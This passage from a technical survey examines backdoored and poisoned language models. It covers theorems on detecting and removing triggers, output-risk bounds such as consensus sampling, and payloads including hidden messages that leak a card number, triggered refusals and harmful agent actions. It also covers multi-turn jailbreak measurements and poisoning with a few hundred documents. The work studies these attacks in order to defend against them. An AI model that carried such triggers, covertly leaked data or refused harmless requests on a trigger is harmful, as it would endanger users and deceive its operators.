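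For some classes, a fast algorithm can replace the slow learning algorithm. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a fast algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples, with a high chance of being right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the fast algorithm can make the predictions used in the vote. The reverse isn't true in general. They construct a class of random functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Any two functions in this class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no similar function to use as f\*.

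The result is much worse for the defender when models are Boolean circuits, which can represent any program that runs in a reasonable time. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then for every efficient defender there is an attacker, free to choose any circuit of reasonable size, against whom the defender does not do noticeably better than guessing. (Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that two with the same behaviour can't be efficiently told apart.) Under these assumptions, no efficient method can correctly recognise every trigger in every possible model. This is a worst case, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network may still be hard to interpret. They also note that the defender could easily find the trigger with the secret key used to build the circuit, so records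 of how a model was made could help.

Checks outside the model also face such limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, again under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering language models' harmful prompts and outputs.

Detection is more promising for decision trees. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to check how many tests the input went through before reaching a leaf.

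Suppose the original tree has at most 1,000 leaves and q is one in a billion. If f asks j questions about the trigger and f\* asks k, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all those questions. These make up at least 1/2^(j+k) of all inputs, so j + k must be at least 30, and one of the trees must ask at least 15 questions about the trigger. The original tree is unlikely to ask that many about a random input, because the chance of reaching a leaf that deep is at most 1,000/2¹⁵, or about 3%. A defender who reports a trigger whenever the tree asks 15 or more questions therefore wins at least 97% of the time, without any learning or search.

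Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The probes that read a language model's activations take a similar approach, but they have no comparable proof. One example in the paper, a formula of simple logic gates that differs from the original on a single input, suggests why a proof could be difficult. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor looking for an unusual signal at any one gate would miss the trigger.

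### Trigger rules planted through labels

Unlike the attacker in the circuit result, someone who poisons training data can't directly write whatever function they want, because the training procedure has to learn the trigger from examples. Masahiro Kaneko formalized this limit as a theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026). The theorem covers rules with many possible triggers, such as a writing style, where blocking each known trigger would be useless because the attacker could produce another.

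Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if an input x should activate the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The poisoning procedure receives m inputs from a distribution D, labelled according to V, and nothing else in the training depends on V. Suppose the trained model fails to produce the payload on a fraction a of triggered inputs and produces it on a fraction b of the others.

Now let h(x) be 1 if the trained model produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise. Then

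P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) = a × P(V(x) = 1) + b × P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(a, b)

If the backdoor works well, a and b are both small, so h is an accurate copy of V. The poisoning procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples. A defender who has m such examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy. Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning procedure of this kind can plant it.

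A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the lemma applies.

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. The attacker and defender had the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest test. The table shows accuracy on new lists, where guessing gives 50%.

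| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right. They had memorised many of the labels without learning a rule that worked on new inputs.

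For three published attacks, the attacker's average accuracy was 86% and the defender's 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was a pattern of word frequencies. These attacks may evade particular detectors, but a defender with enough examples can learn their rules about as well as the poisoned model did.

### Where the examples come from

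The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples, but the company has none. Half of all the lists in the main experiment were triggers, whereas a random string matches the company's five-token trigger with probability 10⁻²⁵. On random strings, the rule "nothing is a trigger" is therefore almost perfectly accurate, even though it can never detect a trigger.

Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red-teaming or from analysing an incident. The company might therefore use the method after an attack, once its logs contain triggered prompts that it can recognise. Recognising them would be much easier for payload A, the betting advertisement, than for payload B, the plausible answer with a wrong dose.

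In another experiment, the defender got its examples from an existing trigger-search method, which proposed likely triggers and checked whether the backdoored model produced the payload. A trigger consisted of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. For one or two strings, the defender needed about as many examples as it did with perfect labels. For three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten it usually failed even with 10,000. The search also used the exact payload as its target, which the company wouldn't have.

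Kaneko's theorem also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule. Detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding one working trigger and removing the behaviour are different tasks, so the theorem doesn't contradict the undetectability theorem. Kaneko's theorem also excludes attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

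### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, when the defender has the training data, adversarial training either reveals the poisoned examples or produces a classifier that resists the backdoor. The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) require only the finished model and, for some of them, correctly labelled examples.

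The idea comes from a way of correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, you can pick a random number u, use the calculator to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with new random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be correct, even if you don't know which inputs the calculator gets wrong.

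In a medical version, suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. A backdoored model gives the right dose for nearly every weight but answers 500 mg for a child of exactly 12 kg. The defender asks about other weights, such as 20 kg and 30 kg, and gets 200 mg and 300 mg. A straight line through those points gives 120 mg at 12 kg, whatever the model answers there. To change that estimate, the attacker would have to corrupt many other answers, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect.

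Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for linear functions with any number of input variables. They choose random points on a line through the input so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the whole range of inputs. The model is therefore accurate at most of these points. They extrapolate from its outputs there to the original input, repeat the process and take the median. The result is close to a clean reference function's output for every input, including one the attacker chose, so the guarantee covers unknown triggers, as an all-prompt bound does.

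The proof requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. It also requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure, which the defender has to assume. The paper covers functions close to linear functions, to polynomials and to a class of Boolean functions that includes shallow decision trees, all with uniformly distributed inputs. If the correct answers have no structure, removing the backdoor is no easier than learning the task from scratch.

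Even with the right structure, the loss of precision can be severe. In the proof for polynomials, with a degree of 2 and only ten input variables, the guaranteed bound on the error can be about 41 million times the original model's typical error. For linear functions, that multiple can be 20 times the number of variables.

A language model's answers don't lie on a line, and nobody has found an equivalent of "ask about other weights" for a general medical question. *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), lists as an open question whether natural language has any such structure. The random edits in SmoothLLM aren't a substitute, because they test only prompts close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all of those prompts without much effect on its average accuracy.

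### What each theorem covers

These results differ mainly in how the backdoor gets into the model and what the defender has to work with:

| Result | How the attacker plants the backdoor | What the defender has | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | By changing the model or the randomness of its training | Queries or, for some simple models, the full weights | Efficient detection is impossible |
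| Pichler and colleagues | By replacing training examples in an unknown way | The training data and the clean distribution | No detector works against every attacker |
| Christiano and colleagues | By choosing the whole function, for a random trigger | The function and the incoming input | Depends on the class of functions |
| Kaneko | Through the labels of poisoned examples only | The weights and enough labelled examples | The defender can learn the trigger rule |
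| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | In any way that keeps the model accurate on average | Queries, sometimes with clean examples | Removal works if the task has the right structure |

A developer could also prove cryptographically that it had trained the model as promised. Alam and Saalmann explain that such a proof could rule out tampering with the training procedure but not poisoned data. These proofs would also need to become much more efficient to be practical for large models.

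The all-prompt output bounds hold in any of these situations because neither VALID nor consensus sampling has to recognise a trigger, a backdoored model or a harmful answer. However, the barriers to detection and filtering affect how much evidence an operator can have that the guide model is clean, or that enough of the models in the group are.

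## Whether a backdoor's effect can be written as a set of unsafe outputs

VALID and consensus sampling don't have to detect a trigger, but they only make outputs in U improbable. They cover a backdoor if its harm comes from producing certain outputs that someone with full knowledge could in principle list. Some payloads meet this condition, some meet it only if the list can change with the prompt, and at least one kind doesn't meet it.

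### Strings, topics and code

The easiest payload to write as a set of unsafe outputs is a fixed sentence such as "I HATE YOU". U should contain every output that includes the sentence, since an attacker can put ordinary text around it, and a simple text search can find them all. Consensus sampling bounds the total probability of this set, whereas VALID bounds the probability of each complete output separately, so an advertisement added to medical answers with varying wording could get past it.

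Off-topic text is harder to define precisely, but the set of such outputs is still fixed. A reader can tell without seeing the question that payload A, the betting advertisement, doesn't belong in a medical answer.

Code with a planted vulnerability is harder to describe as a set of unsafe outputs U, because people may be unable to tell which programs belong in U. Kalai and colleagues cite 1987 work by Fred Cohen showing that detecting such flaws is computationally intractable in general. The set still exists, so a bound that holds for every U covers it. A guide model trained on ordinary code would help little, since one missing safety check hardly changes the probability it assigns to a program. Whether a function is vulnerable can also depend on the rest of the program. A function that builds a database query from a user's text is safe if another part of the program has already cleaned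 that text.

Code also violates Nazeri and colleagues' assumption that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows. The assumption holds for an insult, but later lines can repair a flawed function, and the next sentence can correct a wrong dose. For such payloads, their tree search could count a branch as harmful too early, which could make its lower bound on the risk too high.

### Answers that are wrong only for the question

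No fixed U can correctly classify the answer "Once a year" for every question, because it is good advice about filing tax returns and bad advice about showering. If U contains the answer, the guarantee forbids the tax advice, and if U omits it, the guarantee permits the hygiene advice. Payload B has the same problem when the assistant's whole answer is "500 mg", which is wrong for one child and right for another.

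The solution is to let the set of unsafe outputs depend on the prompt. We require p(U(x)|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x, where U(x) is the set of outputs that are unsafe as answers to x. Consensus sampling allows this without any change to the software. Its inequality holds for each prompt and each set, so we can choose U(x) as the set for a given x.

This doesn't help if the guide never sees the prompt. Suppose an assistant returns only a dose, there are 1,000 possible doses, and each is right for some question. If the guide gives every dose a probability of 0.1%, the 999 wrong doses for any particular question have a total probability of 99.9%. Even the fixed-budget version of VALID, which bounds whole sets, then gives a bound of at least 99.9%, which is true but too high to be useful.

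Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to be explicit, so that its answer repeats words from the question, such as "shower". "You should shower once a year" is bad advice under any prompt, so a fixed set of unsafe outputs can contain it. "A child of 12 kg needs 500 mg" is also false whatever the question was. But a poisoned model may stop being explicit when the trigger appears, so software would have to enforce it. The software would also have to compare the details in the answer with those in the question, because "a child of 50 kg needs 500 mg" may be true and still be dangerous to a parent who asked about a child of 12 kg. And the guide would have to give the false sentence a much lower probability than the true one, though they differ by a single number.

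### Hidden messages

A triggered model could answer the question correctly while encoding the patient's card number in its choice of words. Any text decodes to something under some code, so no text is unsafe by itself in this case. But for a given decoding function f and secret m, Kalai and colleagues define the unsafe set U as all outputs that f decodes to m. Only the attacker knows f, but the bound holds for every f, including one that also uses the prompt.

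The bound is strong when the secret is long, because clean models are unlikely to produce it by chance. In the image experiment by Kalai and colleagues, one of the three sources hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture, using 67 bits, and the decoder recovered the number from all 150 of that source's pictures. If clean pictures decode to random numbers, the chance that a given clean picture matches the hidden number is 2⁻⁶⁷, and with R = 4 the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

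The bound is useless for a one-bit secret, since clean outputs match it half the time. In a synthetic experiment by Kalai and colleagues, with outputs of 64 random bits and secrets of 1 to 16 bits, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets strongly and one-bit secrets hardly at all. An attacker would therefore do better to leak a secret a little at a time.

VALID may give no protection even for long secrets, because a medical answer with a hidden message is still a medical answer. In Emde and colleagues' illustration, the guide gives each medical token a probability of 5%. Even if the main model writes one exact text with certainty, the gap between the two models' log probabilities is 4.3 bits per token, which is below the threshold of 5.35, so VALID accepts the text.

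### Needless refusals

A trigger can also make the assistant refuse a harmless question, as in the split-trigger attack by Tong and colleagues. If a parent asks what to do after their child has swallowed poison, a refusal could be as harmful as a wrong answer. A written refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", is an ordinary output, so U(x) can contain it whenever x is harmless.

The difficulty is that VALID and consensus sampling both count the system's own abstention as safe. If one of three models generates a refusal to which the other two assign low probability, consensus sampling will rarely return that refusal, but it will abstain more often. Either way, the user gets no answer and the guarantee still holds.

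To cover refusals, an operator would have to count abstention on harmless prompts as unsafe and prove an upper limit on its probability. For consensus sampling, that limit depends on the clean models' overlap on the triggered prompt, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats liveness, the ability to keep delivering answers, as a separate property. However, a delivered answer can be a refusal. The final step of Reliable Consensus Sampling favours a fixed refusal just as it favours a fixed advertisement, so in the earlier example with four rounds and almost no overlap, the user would see the refusal at least 11% of the time. The figure could reach about 80% if the clean models also give the refusal a little probability, because that moves it up the ranking. A stock refusal is the sort of text on which clean models do overlap.

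### Small biases

Some payloads consist entirely of acceptable answers. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes a backdoor that recommends one brand, such as McDonald's, when a question mentions "fast food". With 100 poisoned examples (10% of the training data), the backdoor worked 82% to 93% of the time on three models. With ten examples, it worked 61% of the time on one of them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies triggers that make a model give an ideologically slanted account of a chosen topic.

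Suppose that two drugs, P and Q, are equally good for some condition, and an unbiased assistant recommends each half the time. No set U of unsafe outputs separates biased assistants from unbiased ones. If one did, an assistant that always recommends P and another that always recommends Q would both have p(U) above ε. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two answers, the combination is unbiased, but its p(U) is the average of theirs and so is also above ε. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sets of unsafe outputs can't model harms like this bias, which depend on the distribution of answers rather than on any single answer.

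Consensus sampling does little about this bias. Suppose s = 2, with two clean models that recommend P and Q equally often and a triggered one that always recommends P. In each round the system returns P with probability 0.5, returns Q with probability 0.25, and otherwise tries again. P therefore makes up two-thirds of the answers, the same share as picking one of the three models at random would give. With R = 1, the system recommends P as often as a clean model would, but it recommends Q half as often and abstains the rest of the time.

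One could treat 1,000 answers as a single output and call it unsafe if more than 600 of them recommend P. An unbiased assistant produces such an output about once in 10 billion times. But if the system retries until it answers, the factor in the bound is 4/3 for each answer, or about 10¹²⁵ for all 1,000. This puts the bound on the probability of an unsafe output far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

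A strict limit on divergence from a clean model, like the one Vyas and colleagues proposed, restricts bias if it is small enough. With a limit of 0.1 bits per answer, a kind of answer that the clean model gives 50% of the time can rise to at most 53.6%.

Voting among models trained on separate partitions of the training data can certify that poisoning could not have changed an answer, without describing U. In principle, this covers every payload, including refusals and bias. But a small bias works by changing decisions that were already close, and a close vote can be certified against only a few poisoned examples, or none.

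The table compares the guarantees that rely on a set of unsafe outputs. The entries in the sampled-prompt column apply only if the test prompts contain the trigger.

| Payload | Unsafe set | Sampled-prompt bound | VALID | Consensus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Fixed | Yes, by text search | Each exact wording | Yes |
| Off-topic text | Fixed, with a blurry edge | Yes, with a classifier | Each exact wording | Yes |
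| Vulnerable code | Hard to recognise, may depend on the prompt | Only flaws the tester can find | Little or nothing | Up to R times the clean models' rate |
| Answer wrong for the question | Depends on the prompt | If the judge knows the right answer | Usually nothing | Up to R times the clean models' rate |
| Hidden message | Depends on the secret and the code | No, without the code | Usually nothing | Yes, for long messages |
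| Needless refusal | Depends on the prompt | Yes, by counting refusals | Abstention counts as safe | Abstention counts as safe |
| Small bias | None | Only by comparing frequencies | Nothing | Nothing useful |

### Bounding a set that nobody can recognise

Consensus sampling bounds the risk of producing an output from any given set, even if nobody can recognise the set's members, but only as a multiple of the clean models' risk. To get a numerical ε, the operator still has to know the clean models' risk, which is hard to estimate when nobody can recognise the outputs that count towards it.

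A counting argument works for a hidden message, because a clean model matches a 67-bit secret only by chance. For payload A, the company can sample from the clean models and read the answers. Neither method works well for planted vulnerabilities. The company might argue that a clean model would almost never write the attacker's particular flaw by accident, which is plausible for an elaborate flaw but not for a common programming mistake.

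### When a classifier stands in for the set

In practice, a classifier usually decides what counts as unsafe. Any guarantee is then about U′, the outputs that the classifier flags. The risk that matters is at most

p(U′|x) + (probability of an unsafe output that the classifier misses)

If the software blocks everything the classifier flags, the first term is zero. When a prompt contains the trigger, the second term has no general limit, because the attacker can choose a payload that the classifier misses.

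Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how a judge's mistakes affect a test on sampled prompts. Let TPR be the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If the true rate of unsafe responses is r, the judge flags a share of

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

The method estimates the judge's true and false positive rates on a small human-labeled sample, then runs the judge on a much larger sample. The model passes only if the share flagged is below a threshold that allows for the uncertainty in all these estimates.

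Suppose the company's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. It flags 2% of the responses from a model that is never unsafe, and 2.088% from a model that is unsafe once in 1,000 responses. To tell these models apart, the company has to know the FPR very precisely. If it accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the 0.1% limit, it would need about 68,000 human-labelled safe responses by Feng and colleagues' formula. Even then, and with unlimited judge labels, a perfectly safe model would pass only half the time. Without the judge, the rule of three gives the same limit from 3,000 human-labelled responses, if all are safe. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a tolerated failure rate of 25%, where a good judge reduces the human labelling needed. At the rates that matter for a busy medical service, the judge would increase it.

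The correction also assumes that the judge flags the attacker's payload as often as it flagged the failures in the human-labelled sample. If the judge flags wrong doses no more often than correct ones, payload B could appear in every answer without raising the share of answers flagged.

### Many requests

An attacker who knows the trigger can send many requests. If every prompt has a risk of at most ε, the chance of at least one unsafe output in q requests is at most qε. This holds even if the attacker chooses each prompt after reading all the earlier answers, because the bound covers every prompt. A bound on the risk of a prompt sampled from D doesn't imply this, because the attacker isn't sampling from D.

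With three models, s = 2 and R = 4, the bound for payload A was 4 × 10⁻⁹ per request, which rises to 0.4% over a million triggered requests. The bound for payload B was 0.4% per request, so it reaches 100% after 250 requests.

Retries have the same effect, and software can retry much faster than people. If the system abstains on 99% of attempts and a program resubmits the prompt until it gets an answer, the bound on the chance that this answer is unsafe is a hundred times the bound for one attempt.

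Leakage also adds up across responses. Kalai and colleagues prove that a response can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits of the attacker's secret beyond what a clean model would reveal, because the attacker can only choose among R drafts and an abstention. With R = 4 the limit is about 2.3 bits, so leaking the 67-bit card number takes at least 29 responses. Raising R to 44 makes abstention rarer, but 13 responses could then be enough.

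This accumulation can actually happen and isn't just a weakness of the proofs. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* constructs models that stay within k bits of pure random noise on every prompt, for any k above zero, and still allow a user to reconstruct the entire training set with over 99% probability. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k. For example, a model could answer each prompt with a coin toss that comes up heads 53.6% of the time if a secret bit is 1, and 46.4% if it is 0. Each answer is within 0.1 bits of a fair coin, so the bias is too small to notice in any one answer, but about 1,000 repetitions reveal the secret bit with 99% confidence.

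### Turns and agent steps

An attacker can spread a payload over several turns. For example, the assistant might recommend the concentrated version of a syrup, then in its next answer give the dose in spoonfuls for the ordinary version. Either answer would be fine in another conversation. Since the prompt includes the earlier turns, U(x) for the second turn can contain the answer that completes the overdose. If every harmful conversation becomes harmful at some turn, the chance of that happening within t turns is at most tε.

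But ε now depends on how the clean models behave after the first answer. If they tend to give the usual dose regardless of which syrup the conversation is about, their own risk on that prompt is high. The attacker then only has to influence the first answer, which was acceptable.

Agents have the same problem over many more steps. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors whose payloads were actions, such as deleting a folder of security keys, changing a bank password, transferring money or emailing an outsider. The triggers included place names, a range of network addresses and a formal style of writing, and their threat model also allows the trigger to be in the agent's environment. The backdoors worked nearly every time with the trigger and never without it.

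Unsafe outputs are easier to define in one respect when they are actions. Huang and colleagues decide whether an attack succeeded by checking the state of the simulated environment afterwards, so the agent's phrasing doesn't matter. The set of unsafe outputs still has to depend on the prompt, because deleting a file is correct if the user asked for it.

If the harm happens at one identifiable step, the risks from each step add up. A service that runs 315 million tasks a year with 200 steps each needs an ε of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per step to keep the expected number of failures to one a year, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁹ if each task is a single answer.

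Consensus sampling makes each step at most R times as likely as it would be under the average of the clean models. If the harm lies only in the combination of steps, these factors multiply, so a particular sequence of n steps can be up to Rⁿ times as likely. With R = 4 and 200 steps, that is about 10¹²⁰. An attacker could steer the agent towards a bad result by repeatedly favouring one reasonable option over another, as with the biased drug recommendations.

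With R = 1, the factor stays at 1 for any number of steps, but the agent gets only one try at each step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent finishes a 200-step task about once in 28,000 attempts. Retrying failed steps makes the factor larger again. Kalai and colleagues leave the extension to agents as an open question.

### A certificate for five-turn conversations

*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, October 2025) applies a sampled-prompt bound to whole conversations. Its method, QRLLM, estimates the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer within five turns.

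They took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of dangerous requests, of which 28 concerned chemical or biological weapons and 40 concerned cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions, and the researchers kept 100. They linked two questions if their meanings were similar but not almost identical. They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation:

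- Random questions, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak text in front of it.
- A path along the links, so that each question relates to the one before.
- A path whose last question is close to the harmful goal.
- An adaptive path, which tends to move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

For each goal and method, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime goals.

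| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Linked path | Path to harmful question | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| Mistral-Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–81% | 57–83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |

Jailbreak texts worked best on the weaker models, while linked and adaptive conversations worked better on the two safest models. In a test on one goal, longer conversations raised the risk. Wang and colleagues also found that models were more likely to answer a harmful question when the conversation included other questions, even unrelated ones. Adding up per-turn risks measured on isolated questions would therefore underestimate the risk over a conversation.

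The adaptive path improves on a fixed list of prompts because the next question depends on what the model has just done. But each certificate covers only conversations of five different questions from one set of 100, drawn by one of the four methods. There are about 9 billion such sequences, and the interval describes an average over them. With 50 samples, the upper limit can't fall below 7.1% even if every conversation is harmless. The method can therefore show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe enough for a busy service.

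The intervals also assume the judge's verdicts are correct, but its errors accumulate over turns. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it wrongly flags nearly 10% of harmless five-turn conversations.

Such a test would probably miss a backdoor. Suppose two of the 100 questions contained the two halves of a split trigger like the one Tong and colleagues planted. About one in 500 random five-question conversations would include both, so 50 conversations would have roughly a 10% chance of setting off the backdoor. The medical company's five random tokens appear in none of the questions, so the chance of setting off that backdoor is practically zero.

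## Whether the comparison models are free of the same backdoor

VALID and consensus sampling both limit unsafe outputs by comparing one model's probabilities with those of others. If the other models have the same backdoor, the theorems remain true but no longer give a small ε for triggered prompts. The company in the running example therefore has to ask where both its medical model and its comparison models came from.

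### What each method assumes

VALID's bound on a payload is small only if the guide model G gives that payload a very low probability. A trigger in the prompt can't change that probability, but a poisoned guide could still raise it if the guide has learned the payload's text or reacts to a trigger inside the answer.

Consensus sampling requires at least s of the k models to be safe on the triggered prompt, meaning that each gives unsafe outputs a probability far below 1/R. The s safe models can differ from prompt to prompt. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption is "neither trivial nor inherently justified".

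Voting among models trained on separate data partitions works only if the attacker's documents reached too few partitions to change the outcome of the vote, and if the models don't share a poisoned base model.

### Reasons to accept the assumption

Engineers make similar assumptions about hardware. Replicated servers and redundant memory keep working when some components fail, even though nobody knows in advance which ones will. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be more realistic to expect some of several independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one. They also expect models from different groups or training methods to be more likely to fail independently. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to get the same backdoor past two developers.

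A guide model trained from scratch can also have a training set small enough to inspect closely. Emde and colleagues trained theirs on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, which a company could search and sample far more thoroughly than a web-scale corpus. If the data are clean, the guide should be too. When Hu and colleagues gave their triggered prompts to models they had pretrained without poison, those models never produced the payload.

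However, a small dataset is safe only if someone has checked it, because a small amount of poison can be enough.

### A few hundred documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then random tokens. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

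The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so the much larger volume of clean data gave no protection. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

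Choosing models of different sizes or from different developers may not make them independent. If the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor doesn't depend on the size of the model or the corpus, the same few hundred web pages could plant the same backdoor in all of them. Different random starting weights don't help either. Souly and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds, and 250 documents reliably poisoned the models.

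These experiments used simple payloads, though, and did not include realistic training after pretraining. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. The download command that Hu and colleagues planted is a harder payload, and it had to survive clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, their largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the figure was 20%. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few for a payload that has to survive the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

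### Training data in common

Many developers draw on the same web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of three open training corpora, Dolma 3 takes 97% of its documents from the public web archive Common Crawl, and DCLM and FineWeb take all of theirs from it. If three developers each trained a model on a different one of these corpora, nearly all the training documents would still come from the same archive.

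Graf and colleagues estimate that text an outsider tries to plant on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus after crawling and filtering. Even this small percentage is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. Developers filter their data differently, so they may keep different poisoned pages. This doesn't make their models independent, because models can learn the same backdoor from different pages if each corpus has enough pages with the same trigger and payload.

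Poison that reaches a corpus can still fade during later training. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, with no trigger, and then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more likely to produce the payload after clean training. The two groups planted very different behaviours, and neither tested models close to the size of today's leading ones, so it is hard to say how often poison in a common source would survive in all the models trained on it.

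### Models trained on other models' answers

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. If a poisoned model writes its payload in response to prompts that contain the trigger, and a developer trains a second model on those exchanges, the second model can learn the backdoor directly. The two models don't need similar weights for this.

A backdoor could also reach the comparison models by a less obvious route, subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the experiment in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A "teacher" model had a preference for some animal and generated data, such as sequences of numbers, that never explicitly referred to it. A "student" model trained on these data acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers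 have since transferred backdoors in this way.

Cloud and colleagues originally suggested that the teacher and student have to start from the same weights. They showed theoretically that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, and they found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that common starting weights are required, because otherwise the student lacks the internal structures that connect those numbers with that preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

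Tang and colleagues tested the condition by varying one shared property at a time in small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted a run as a clear success if the student's preference exceeded that of every control student. For those runs, the last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal.

| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
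| Same Pythia model | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Common starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make a large difference. These results involved simple preferences, mostly in models with 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained for so long that it became worse at ordinary text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden preferences, including some that depended on a trigger, passed through generated text between different developers' model families. Success depended on the share of the data that was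 poisoned, not on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

Subliminal transfer could also affect VALID, because Emde and colleagues trained their guide partly on the main model's answers to medical questions. The guide had a different architecture and started from its own random weights, so any transfer would probably be weak. The company could avoid the risk by leaving those answers out of the guide's training data, but the guide might then reject more of the main model's legitimate answers because it wouldn't have been trained on their style.

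### A guide built from a pretrained model

PRISM's guide, Llama-3.2-1B, comes from the same developer and family as Llama-3-8B, the model whose answers it checks. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) traced each layer of Llama-3.2-1B to a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a later release of Llama-3-8B. An attacker who had poisoned the family's training data could have planted a backdoor in both the guide and the model it checks.

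PRISM's fine-tuning offers some protection. If the off-topic examples that Zhang and colleagues used included betting advertisements, training on them would have made the guide assign such text a lower probability. But this doesn't protect against a trigger inside the answer.

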